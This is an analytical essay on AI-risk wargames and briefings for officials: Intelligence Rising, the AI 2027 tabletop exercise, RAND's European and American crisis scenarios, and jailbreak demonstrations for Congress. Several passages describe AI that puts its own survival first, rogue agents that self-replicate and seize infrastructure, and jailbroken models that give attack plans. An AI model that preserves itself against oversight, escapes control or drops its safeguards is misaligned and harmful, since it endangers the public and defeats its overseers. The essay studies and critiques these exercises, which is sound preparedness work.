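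Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived the game after joining a three-person role-play about the future of AI during a visit to Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. In early versions of the game, players chose their own roles and could do whatever they liked, and a facilitator decided what happened next. By 2020, when Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described the project in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, they had tested it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people each and had begun to write fixed rules. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game.

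### The rules

Four teams usually play: the United States, China, and two technology companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet and China's Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has units of "AI talent", which stand for researchers, data and computing power.

A round takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything a player thinks of, such as a law, a treaty offer, a recruitment drive, a hack or a naval blockade. At least one must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers chose the limit of two to make attention scarce.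 For example, a government team that uses both actions on an election has none left for AI.

Each team also assigns all its talent to research. Basic research opens the next level of technology, and development turns existing technology into something useful. For example, a team can develop the first level of language model into a text-completion product worth one point of budget, or into automated propaganda worth one point of soft power. Safety projects use the same talent. Teams can keep their research secret.

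The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, rolling six-sided dice with a five or six counting as a success, and tells the players how the world has changed. New technologies create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between teams lower global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

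A team wins if one of its four scores is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full round, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. The game has two such technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the game means a single system that pursues goals on its own. Comprehensive AI services are a broad collection of AI tools that together could do as much as AGI. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. A final dice roll usually decides whether the technology is safe. The slides list no way for all four teams to win together.

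### One turn, worked through

In the fourth round of a hypothetical game of Intelligence Rising, global stability has fallen to 4. Alphabet leads in research and has five units of talent. A US presidential election is due at the end of the round.

The American players ask Alphabet to take safety seriously, and Alphabet's players agree. Alphabet publicly announces a joint safety institute with the government, but secretly spends part of its budget hiring researchers away from its rivals. It assigns one unit of talent to a safety project and secretly assigns the other four to the research that would open the last level of technology.

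The US team uses one action to pass a law against automated propaganda, which has been causing trouble since the second round, and uses the other on a jobs programme to help the president's party. China publicly proposes a treaty to slow AI development and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's computers. Tencent recruits researchers and shares its results with China.

The facilitator rolls the dice, each of which has a one-in-three chance of success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's four dice give its secret research a chance of 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, and its one die on safety gives that project a 33% chance. The research succeeds and the safety project fails. China rolls two dice for the hack, a 56% chance, and gets in. Its players now know that Alphabet, which has just promised to be careful, put four-fifths of its researchers into racing ahead.

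China's players may have meant their treaty offer, but they now have good reason to think that signing would leave them behind, so next round they will either put everything into catching up or launch an attack. The American players hear about the breakthrough when the facilitator announces it, after they have used both their actions.

Alphabet's players can defend what they did, because a slower company might have lost its lead to a rival they trusted less. But moving one unit of talent to safety would have lowered their chance of a breakthrough only from 80% to 70%, while raising their chance of a safety success from 33% to 56%. That trade would be good for the world, but a player worried about Tencent could easily reject it. The lesson for the US team is that by the time a harm is clear enough to legislate against, the technology behind it may be out of date. China's players have seen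 why a treaty needs inspections.

In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, the game ends with a debrief in which the facilitator reveals the secret moves, and players discuss what surprised them and which of the facilitator's rulings they disagree with. The designers consider the debrief crucial, partly because it helps players absorb what happened and exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

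### Why acting a part might teach something

The designers drew on older research into role-play. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict what the parties to a conflict would decide. Experts and novices both did very badly when told to imagine themselves in the other party's position. Groups that acted out the roles together came much closer to the real decisions. The designers attribute this to the fact that one person, however expert, can't think through how several rivals with different goals will react to one another.

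They also cite experiments in which people interpreted the same information differently depending on the role they had been given. A civil servant who plays Alphabet's chief executive and catches herself explaining away a safety warning learns something about the pressure on chief executives that she might not have learned from a presentation.

The research on conflicts is evidence about forecasting, though. The players' decisions matched the real ones better, but that doesn't show whether they understood the conflict better a month later. The researchers could also check the decisions against what really happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to build AGI.

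The game also takes a lot of players' time. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game lasts four to five hours and a shortened one about three. Few ministers who would give ControlAI 45 minutes could spare that long. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the team had worked hard on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". Online games suit busy people better, but he finds that online players lose interest or start answering emails.

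CSER says the game's first purpose is to make very advanced AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and companies and to students. Gruetzemacher said he would like to run the game for members of the Trump administration, to help them realise that developers need some coordination. Both aims are closer to advocacy than to education. But CSER also wants to pass on the main lessons of AI governance research and to study how people think about rivalry, and a sceptic could take part in either without changing their mind.

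### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38: university courses (seven), think tanks or non-profits (seven), student groups (six), training courses outside universities (six), AI companies (four), academic groups (three), insurance companies (two) and groups labelled only "other" (three). The study's appendix lists every game, and none has a government client. Individual officials may have played on a training course, but the study has no category for them.

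Companies raced each other in almost every game in which the teams made all their research public. They spent much of their time persuading governments, including the other side's, that AI safety was important. They then put most of their own talent into making AI more capable, and either rushed to work on safety near the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

The facilitators gave almost every team that was about to deploy a transformative system an explicit choice to delay. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of these players already knew about AI safety and had spent the afternoon talking about it. Some groups did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often avoided catastrophe. It seems to have been easier to stop while AGI was still some way off.

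In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and at least one usually cheated. Without an agreement, the side that was behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the technology, but military conflict never improved the ending. Spies and hackers often stole research late in the game from teams that hadn't protected it.

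Government teams mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were automating large parts of the economy. By the fourth turn, global stability had often dropped from 7 to 2 or 3. The American team also lost time to elections, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted the team's agreements.

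In the games that ended better, states coordinated, began to build trust years before the crisis, and backed their agreements with thorough checks. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for safety, sometimes only halfway through.

### How far to trust the recollections

Nearly all of this comes from the memories of Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, ran the sessions, answered the questions about them and co-wrote the paper. They were paid for some of the games, though about half were free. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described most of these problems themselves.

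Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who hadn't run any of the games, prepared notes for each of the three facilitators from the forms that person had filled in after play. Each facilitator listed his answers separately before the three sorted them into groups together. But only 17 of the 43 games had such a form. For the rest, a facilitator might be recalling a game from three years earlier, sometimes with the help of a report written for the client. The three had also been exchanging lessons throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

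The study rarely gives counts. It uses phrases such as "most games", "a large minority" and "quite a few", so a reader can't tell whether a pattern appeared in 15 games or 30. Vivid endings are also easier to remember than dull ones, so a nuclear exchange in one session may affect a facilitator's sense of what usually happens.

The players were also unusual. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, over half were training to do so. Only four games may have had no players of either kind. Such people make realistic moves, which helps anyone using the game to explore possible futures. But their games are poor evidence of what a policymaker from outside AI, such as a transport minister, would do or learn.

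The games' portrayals of China need particular caution. The facilitators saw Chinese teams put safety first more consistently than American ones, and say that over the years they have grown more accepting of China "winning" the race, provided an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But most players came from the United States and Europe. The facilitators also report that many players were much less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and they doubt that confidence in a role makes the portrayal accurate. The games therefore show how a fairly small circle of Western players imagines the Chinese government, and these portrayals seem to have influenced the facilitators' own views of China's real leaders.

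The evidence on what players learned is even thinner. The facilitators think that large changes of belief are possible. They describe players who came to take rapid change seriously, became humbler about their plans, or realised how much cyber-security matters. Players also resisted some ideas, such as a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to control everything. The study presents these as impressions formed during play and just afterwards.

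It promises a more rigorous evaluation using surveys and interviews. According to CSER's page, organisers survey participants before and after the exercise, and publications using the results will appear shortly. No such evaluation seems to have come out. One would be feasible, since researchers have already measured the effects of World Climate, a role-play of United Nations climate talks. Until the Intelligence Rising surveys are public, nobody outside the project can tell how often players change their minds, in which direction, or for how long.

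### Do the rules contain the conclusions?

The rules of Intelligence Rising give considerable support to the objection that players learn only what the designers already believed. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider that it might be faster than they had expected. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The study's finding that governments fell behind is therefore partly a result of the game's design.

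| Recurring pattern | What the rules contribute |
|---|---|
| Companies race each other | Teams win separately, and safely developing a transformative technology wins the game |
| Governments react too late | Companies outrun any government that doesn't act early |
| US elections upset long-term plans | The facilitator rolls dice for an election every two turns |
| Players' worries move from privacy and bias to catastrophe | Later technologies have larger effects |
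| Nobody holds back a finished system | The facilitator offers a delay, but teams often reach this point on the last turn |
| Some team argues for safety | Nothing requires it, though it can earn soft power |

The refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the game's rules than the governments' lateness is, because the players had a real choice. Even so, players who know the game will end in ten minutes have little to gain from waiting and want to see how the story finishes, whereas a real chief executive has to live in the world after the launch.

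Much also depends on the facilitator, who decides such questions as whether the United States can nationalise a company and how safe an advanced system is. The three facilitators sometimes handled these questions differently. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that results in the free-form games relied heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or beliefs about how the world works. The fixed rules reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

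The designers can reply that they are teaching people about incentives, and that the forecast is there only to create those incentives. They say they never intended to convince players that the game's timetable was accurate. A player can reject the timetable and still see why two companies that both prefer caution might hurry. They add that real progress after 2020 was closer to the game's pace than to the slower one they had expected.

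That reply is reasonable, but the game's incentives are also assumptions. In the game, whoever first builds a safe transformative system wins. In reality, a company's rivals might catch up within months, a court might hold it liable for the damage, or several firms might prosper side by side. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that start-ups barely feature in the game, although they have built many of the leading products, and that companies that release their models openly were hard to represent. Because the rules encourage a race, players would be wrong to conclude from the game that one is inevitable, but they can usefully learn which conditions cause it and what would have to change to stop it.

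Specialists in policy games sometimes run one scenario under different conditions to see how people's decisions change. To test how much the scoring leads teams to race and refuse to delay, the organisers could give half their groups a shared victory, in which all four teams win if they deploy a safe system together, and keep everything else the same. If those teams still raced and refused to delay, the scoring would explain less of their behaviour. If they cooperated, players would have seen for themselves how much their decisions depend on what the winner gets. The study includes a call for others to build their own AI role-plays so that people can compare results.

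### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which a player acts as the AI. It grew out of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI systems become better than the best human researchers at improving AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The written scenario has two endings, one disastrous and one less so, and players in the exercise can look for others.

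Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he describes the other players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, while a round in Intelligence Rising covers two years. AI abilities grew at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, regardless of how the players prepared before the session.

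Adler began by rolling dice to decide what his character valued. The roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose. The dice represent the view, shared by Adler and the project's staff, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Someone who thinks developers will solve that problem would object to this part of the game's setup.

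Having a person play the AI makes loss of control easier to grasp. In Intelligence Rising, players never interact with the AI, and a dice roll at the end usually settles whether it is safe. In the exercise Adler played, the person playing the AI talks to the president and has reasons for what the AI does. Adler says the role showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers wanted. He also points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his.

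According to the title of his essay, the session changed how he thinks about AI risk. This has some value as testimony from an experienced participant, but he agreed with the exercise's central claim about AI behaviour before the session began.

Adler's fellow players had experience in fields such as AI and national security, but other sessions have been open to the public. A Montréal AI safety group advertised a ticketed session. According to its event page, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the game opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. In the original scenario, superhuman AI already exists by then, so the organisers had delayed the timeline but kept the rapid acceleration that follows. Roles include the US government, China, the press and public, and the company's leadership and safety team, which are played separately.

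Animal advocates have also adapted the exercise. For *AGI × Animals Wargame*, they ran it once unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote their own scenario about animal welfare. They chose players who might influence the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise, from governments and AI companies to meat producers and makers of alternative proteins. The game took three hours and had four rounds. They describe their starting forecast as amateur. They kept the format but replaced its subject, which suggests that much of what players take away depends on who writes the scenario.

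Unlike either game, RAND's exercises start from a single acute crisis, which participants discuss with a simulated National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The AI Futures exercise follows a longer story in which several sides pursue their own goals, so it raises the same question as Intelligence Rising about what players learn. No before-and-after data from it appear to be public.

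## Crisis exercises for senior officials: RAND in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has persuaded senior officials to take part in exercises about a single emergency, whereas none of the Intelligence Rising games that the facilitators studied had a government client. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, the officials played cabinet members in a country where criminals were using an AI model for large-scale cyber attacks. RAND published its findings on 1 July 2026.

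### The "Day After" method

RAND based these sessions on a method it had used in the early 1990s to study nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had just broken up, more countries seemed likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and the US Air Force wanted to know what this meant for American strategy. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president preparing for a National Security Council meeting (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993, *"The Day After..." Study*).

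The groups worked through three steps and wrote the president a memo at the end of each. They began on "the day of" a dangerous change, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons. They then moved to "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back months or years to "the day before" and considered what the United States could do now to prevent such a crisis or limit the damage. By the time they discussed prevention, they had found out which options they would lack in an emergency.

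The 239 participants included military officers, civil servants, congressional staff, journalists and analysts, and each took part in at least one of four scenarios. In one scenario, two newly nuclear-armed states in South Asia, neither a close US ally, fought each other, and most participants leaned against intervening. In another, a regional enemy attacked South Korea, an important ally, and participants mostly favoured military action but strongly preferred not to use nuclear weapons.

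Millot and colleagues had considered a questionnaire but rejected it because they could not draw a random sample of the people who shape defence policy, and they thought percentages would make the results look more precise than they were. They also rejected a game with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power, because each game might have developed differently, making the groups' decisions hard to compare. Giving every group the same crisis avoided that problem.

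The purpose was to find out what Washington's defence experts would recommend, not to change their minds. Millot and colleagues did not claim that the results had statistical weight.

### The FlowGPT crisis

RAND Europe developed the three European sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials attended each session.

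In the first of two turns, the officials learn that criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out cyber attacks. Their government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. This is embarrassing, but it also helps them press the company to block users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company can do all of this because it runs the model on its own computers.

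In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Even if the officials persuaded FlowGPT's maker to cut off the criminals, the criminals can now switch to the rival model.

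The officials had trouble deciding when a series of cyber attacks becomes a national crisis. If criminals disrupted two hospitals, a port and a regional bank within ten days, the national cyber agency might treat the attacks as four routine cases, because it may have dealt with each kind before. A minister who saw all four together might want to call an emergency meeting. The officials in the exercise had no agreed trigger for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding.

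Acting against FlowGPT's maker was hard for a different reason. The cabinet would have to admit that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted, and would suffer politically and economically for acting against a strategic asset. With better technical advice, ministers might learn how dangerous the model was, but they would still have reasons to hope that the danger was exaggerated.

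The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves. They depended on the risk assessments that the developer chose to provide, and the developer had an interest in keeping its product on the market. They also discussed how to protect critical infrastructure, and proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to staging mock attacks on important systems. They considered whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

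### The six priorities

The officials identified six priorities for governments to work on before a real crisis.

| Priority | The problem in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis | Officials debated what they were facing |
| Review cyber defences systematically | Agencies didn't know which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first |
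| Build independent capacity to evaluate AI risks | The government relied on the developer's account of its own model |
| Prepare targeted crisis communications | Broad warnings and silence were both less useful than practical advice to the people most exposed |
| Set up international arrangements that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun |
| Arrange for developers to share information with government | The developer decided what officials found out |

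For the last of these, the officials suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage. A government could make disclosure a condition of a grant or contract while the company still wants the money. That would not help with a foreign developer that has released an open-weight model and wants nothing from the government.

Agreeing on a threshold is also difficult. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action, and they cite climate negotiations as an example. A trigger that officials can count, such as the number of hospitals out of action, would be harder to dispute than one that depends on how capable a model is.

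Some of the officials' priorities follow closely from the scenario's design. The designers gave them no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT, and the officials concluded that governments need one. One of the designers' partners, the AI Security Institute, does this kind of testing for the British government. But the gap also exists outside the scenario. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has the legal authority to regulate frontier models but no equivalent of the British institute, with the secure facilities and close relationships needed to test them.

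RAND's summary combines the results from the three countries. It doesn't give the number of officials who supported each priority or show whether the German, Dutch and French officials disagreed. That would be useful to know because awareness of frontier AI is uneven across European governments, according to RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*.

### Testing plans and changing beliefs

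An exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, change what participants believe, or both, but the two effects require different evidence. Suppose officials discover that no ministry can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. That gap exists regardless of what the participants think about AI, so an outsider can confirm it by reading the law and check a year later whether the government has acted. Measuring changes in belief requires questioning participants before and after the exercise and comparing their answers with those of similar officials who did not take part.

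Officials can find gaps in their preparedness even if they disagree about the size of the risk. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it is much easier for governments to work out what response a scenario would require than to rank scenarios by probability. Their example is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask today who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

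RAND's published summary of the European sessions covers only gaps and priorities. It includes no measure of what the officials believed about AI risk before or after the exercise, so readers can't tell whether they left much more worried or reassured that colleagues were taking the subject seriously.

An earlier "Day After" exercise provides a little evidence about participants' beliefs. In 1995 the US Defense Department asked RAND to apply the method to cyber conflict, partly to improve senior officials' understanding of a new, technical subject. In the scenario, Iran attacks American and Saudi information systems around the year 2000. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, found that participants did not strongly agree on how serious the threat was. But they observed that participants' general view of it almost always seemed to become more serious as the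 exercise went on. Their own view had changed in the same way, because the longer they studied the subject, the more problems they found with no good solution.

This is the organisers' impression, and they published no figures to support it. The scenario was also unusually severe. Molander and colleagues admit that they deliberately packed the worst plausible threats they had found into a short period. Participants who became more worried may have learned how vulnerable computer networks were, but they may also have overestimated how likely such a severe crisis was.

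The same difficulty applies to FlowGPT. Officials who manage a simulated AI crisis have to accept during the session that the crisis has happened. This is reasonable in a test of plans, just as a fire drill assumes a fire, but it becomes a problem if participants leave with a higher estimate of the risk because they can now picture the event vividly.

RAND could check for this by comparing officials who had taken part in an exercise with officials still waiting for one, much as ControlAI could have done with its briefings. It could ask both groups factual questions, such as who has the power to restrict a model, and have them estimate the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack within two years. With about 25 people in each group, the comparison would reliably detect only a large difference. But the factual questions would at least separate officials who had learned something from those who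 had only become more anxious.

### RAND's American games

RAND's exercises in the United States test more extreme scenarios. The exercises last two hours and require no preparation, so that RAND can repeat them with many groups (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). The players are members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology otherwise much as they are today.

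In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025, a huge cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

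The late discovery matters because the right response depends on who attacked. Players thought that if China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States should move to prevent further Chinese action, for example against Taiwan. If a runaway AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. It would be very hard to do both. A player who had recommended mobilising against China in the first turn would have made the second turn's problem worse. Playing through this teaches the value of knowing who is behind an attack more memorably than reading a sentence about it in a briefing paper.

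Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have broken into. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do so selectively or quickly enough. Private companies would own many of the machines, and foreign firms would have built some. Players asked for a detailed plan, faster ways of analysing AI models, and a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives.

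Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four games were current or former members of government, and 11 of those were in the last game. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, many of whom RAND had invited because they already knew about AI policy. The results are useful for planning because they show what a fairly specialised group thinks the government lacks, but they are weak evidence of how a cabinet with little knowledge of AI would behave.

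Some of the gaps had also appeared in the 1995 cyber exercise. Its participants lacked a good way to tell an attack from an accident or to identify the attacker, and some doubted that the government could shut down infrastructure during a crisis. Perhaps nobody had filled those gaps in thirty years. But the format may also encourage such findings, since players who begin with an unexplained attack will ask for better ways to explain attacks.

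RAND has since run a game about biological risk more often, with ten sessions and 119 participants by April 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic.

The American games usually leave out the "day before", the step in which the nuclear groups considered prevention, though facilitators added a version of it in some sessions. Smith and colleagues think the government is unlikely to deal with very advanced AI mainly through policies made in advance, and will more likely develop policy in response to crises and incidents. If they are right, officials need to practise crisis management. But an official who practises only that may not ask whether the government should have allowed or funded the dangerous system.

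### Did the exercises lead to plans, budgets or rules?

An exercise leads most directly to a plan when the organisation running it intends to write one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts took part in the four-hour event, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The agency kept the details secret, but said the scenario concerned current threats to AI systems and how government and companies could share information about them.

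The agency planned to use the lessons in a guide to responding to AI security incidents, which it expected to publish by the end of that year. An official told Axios that the agency had also learned from the exercise whom to contact at each company, and the companies had learned whom to contact in government. This result is modest, but staff can use a list of contacts the next day, while a new evaluation centre may take years to build.

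The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held its session on 8 April 2025, during a symposium in Washington. Participants played government bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China. They received ambiguous reports that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for these events, and that it seemed impossible to write a plan covering every possibility. The only follow-up announced in the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) is more research, paid for by a foundation.

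The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, had brought together emergency services, federal officials and AI experts in Fairfax County, Virginia, that January. They heard presentations on how AI was improving, then discussed how people might use it to disrupt emergency calls and other public safety work. The organisation's director said the discussions should be a "wake-up call" for government officials, so he was presenting the exercise as a reason for them to worry more as well as a test of their readiness. The organisation's announcement includes no plan, budget or rule that resulted from the exercise.

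Military planners have begun to include AI in larger exercises. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes a three-day NATO exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that combined cyber attacks on critical infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation. In that exercise a human enemy used AI as a weapon, which fits the work armed forces already do better than a runaway AI system would.

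RAND's European summary doesn't name a government that has adopted any of the six priorities, but it came out too soon to be a fair test. A bigger concern is who should act on the results. In the 1990s, the Air Force and the Defense Department commissioned the exercises and were waiting for the findings. RAND started the American AI series itself and funded it from its own income and gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. RAND says these donors have no influence over the findings. Officials can learn a great deal from such a session, but they may return to departments that never asked for the results.

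A government that relies on one scenario may prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the UK, where pandemic influenza topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues propose testing each government capability against a wide range of AI crises, with eight scenarios for each of four kinds of threat: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power.

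In their own trial, they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so they treat the results as illustrative. In those ratings, existing institutions could handle part of a cyber or biological crisis without special preparation, but were much less ready for loss of control. If the ratings are right, the FlowGPT sessions tested European governments on one of the AI emergencies they are better prepared for.

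The UK already checks its readiness for many kinds of emergency through its National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 the assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time the government had a team challenge the findings. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the country's main risk assessment still treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

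## Demonstrations, short courses and placements for officials

FlowGPT was fictional, so the officials in RAND's European sessions had no real model to examine. Officials can learn about the technology more directly by watching or using a model, by spending a few days with researchers, or by hosting a specialist in their office for a year or two.

### What officials saw

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He carried a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, which held a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a recipe an AI chatbot had given him. The ingredients could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

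An official who associates biological weapons with large state laboratories would remember that box. It is less informative about AI, because Casagrande had the training to tell whether the chatbot's advice was right, and an amateur might not. To judge how much the chatbot had added to the danger, the officials would also have needed to know how much of its advice was already in textbooks, and whether someone without laboratory experience could have done the assembly.

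Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that his company had briefed government officials on its assessment of biological risk, and that all of them found the results "disquieting", as Fox News reported. This account of their reaction comes from the company that briefed them. Amodei said the AI tools of the time could fill in some of the steps towards a biological attack, but only "incompletely and unreliably". His main warning was about the systems he expected two to three years later. A demonstration can support a claim about current tools, but to assess his extrapolation to later systems, officials would have had to look at how quickly earlier models had improved.

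The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy organisation that ran the Fairfax County exercise, has also held demonstrations for Congress. On 24 February 2025 it brought research groups from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) describes congressional staffers and Representative Bill Foster trying out AI tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments. Students from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, showed how criminals could combine imitated voices with automated phone calls. In March the centre held a cyber-security briefing that included an AI agent for spear phishing (sending scam messages tailored to each victim). A panel from industry and universities then discussed the risks and what Congress could do about them, according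 to Center for AI Policy's *March 2025 Hill Briefing on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

A staffer can judge a faked voice by listening to it, but has to take a researcher's word that a virus design would work, because the staffer sees only the output on a screen. Visitors may still have found the two exhibits equally alarming.

The centre's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said he was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. He presumably wouldn't have considered it a success if a staffer had left less worried, so the event was closer to advocacy than to education. The centre's announcement doesn't give the number of visitors or any measure of what they learned.

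A demonstration on 22 April 2026 was reported in more detail. The House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed session with researchers from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that members could question "jailbroken" models, which lack the usual safeguards. The organisers concealed the names of the models, some of which were American and some foreign.

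NCITE's researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's celebration of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The model with its safeguards in place refused, while the other, whose refusal mechanism someone had disabled, gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in less than three seconds. Another Republican, Gabe Evans, said that the models without safeguards had answered questions about how to make a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, noticed that most of the tools were easy to obtain and concluded that the wrong person was now more likely to get one.

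Giving both models the same request was a good way to explain what a safeguard does, and Ogles's conclusion about access follows from what he saw. The quality of the answers was much harder for members to judge. A fluent reply about a nuclear bomb isn't a working design, and a builder would still need material that governments guard closely. A kidnapping plan written in three seconds may contain only what a criminal could work out in an afternoon. To know what the models added, members would have had to compare the answers with ordinary web search results, and Nickel mentions no such comparison.

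The researchers also covered cyber attacks, though members said the session was largely about terrorism. Because the models' names were hidden, members couldn't tell whether any was a frontier model, so they could learn little about what the newest systems can do to computer networks. A government needs its own specialists and early access to the models to find that out, which Britain's AI Security Institute had for Mythos and Fable.

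### The worst of many attempts

A presenter who wants to alarm an audience can run a model a hundred times and show only a run that went wrong. If the model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one such run in a hundred is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A short video of that run would be as frightening as one of a model that does the same thing in 60% of attempts, and officials who saw only the videos could not tell the two models apart.

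How serious this objection is depends on the presenter's claim. One example can prove that something is possible, such as removing a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. A politician can easily miss this difference when watching a short video of an AI scheming, such as the Apollo Research one that ControlAI uses, and hearing that AI systems deceive people.

Presenters can answer the objection by reporting how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. For this success rate to be trustworthy, they have to decide in advance how many attempts to make and what counts as success, and then count every attempt. They should also say whether the safeguards were on and what instructions the model had. If judging success takes expertise, as with a virus design, an independent specialist should do it.

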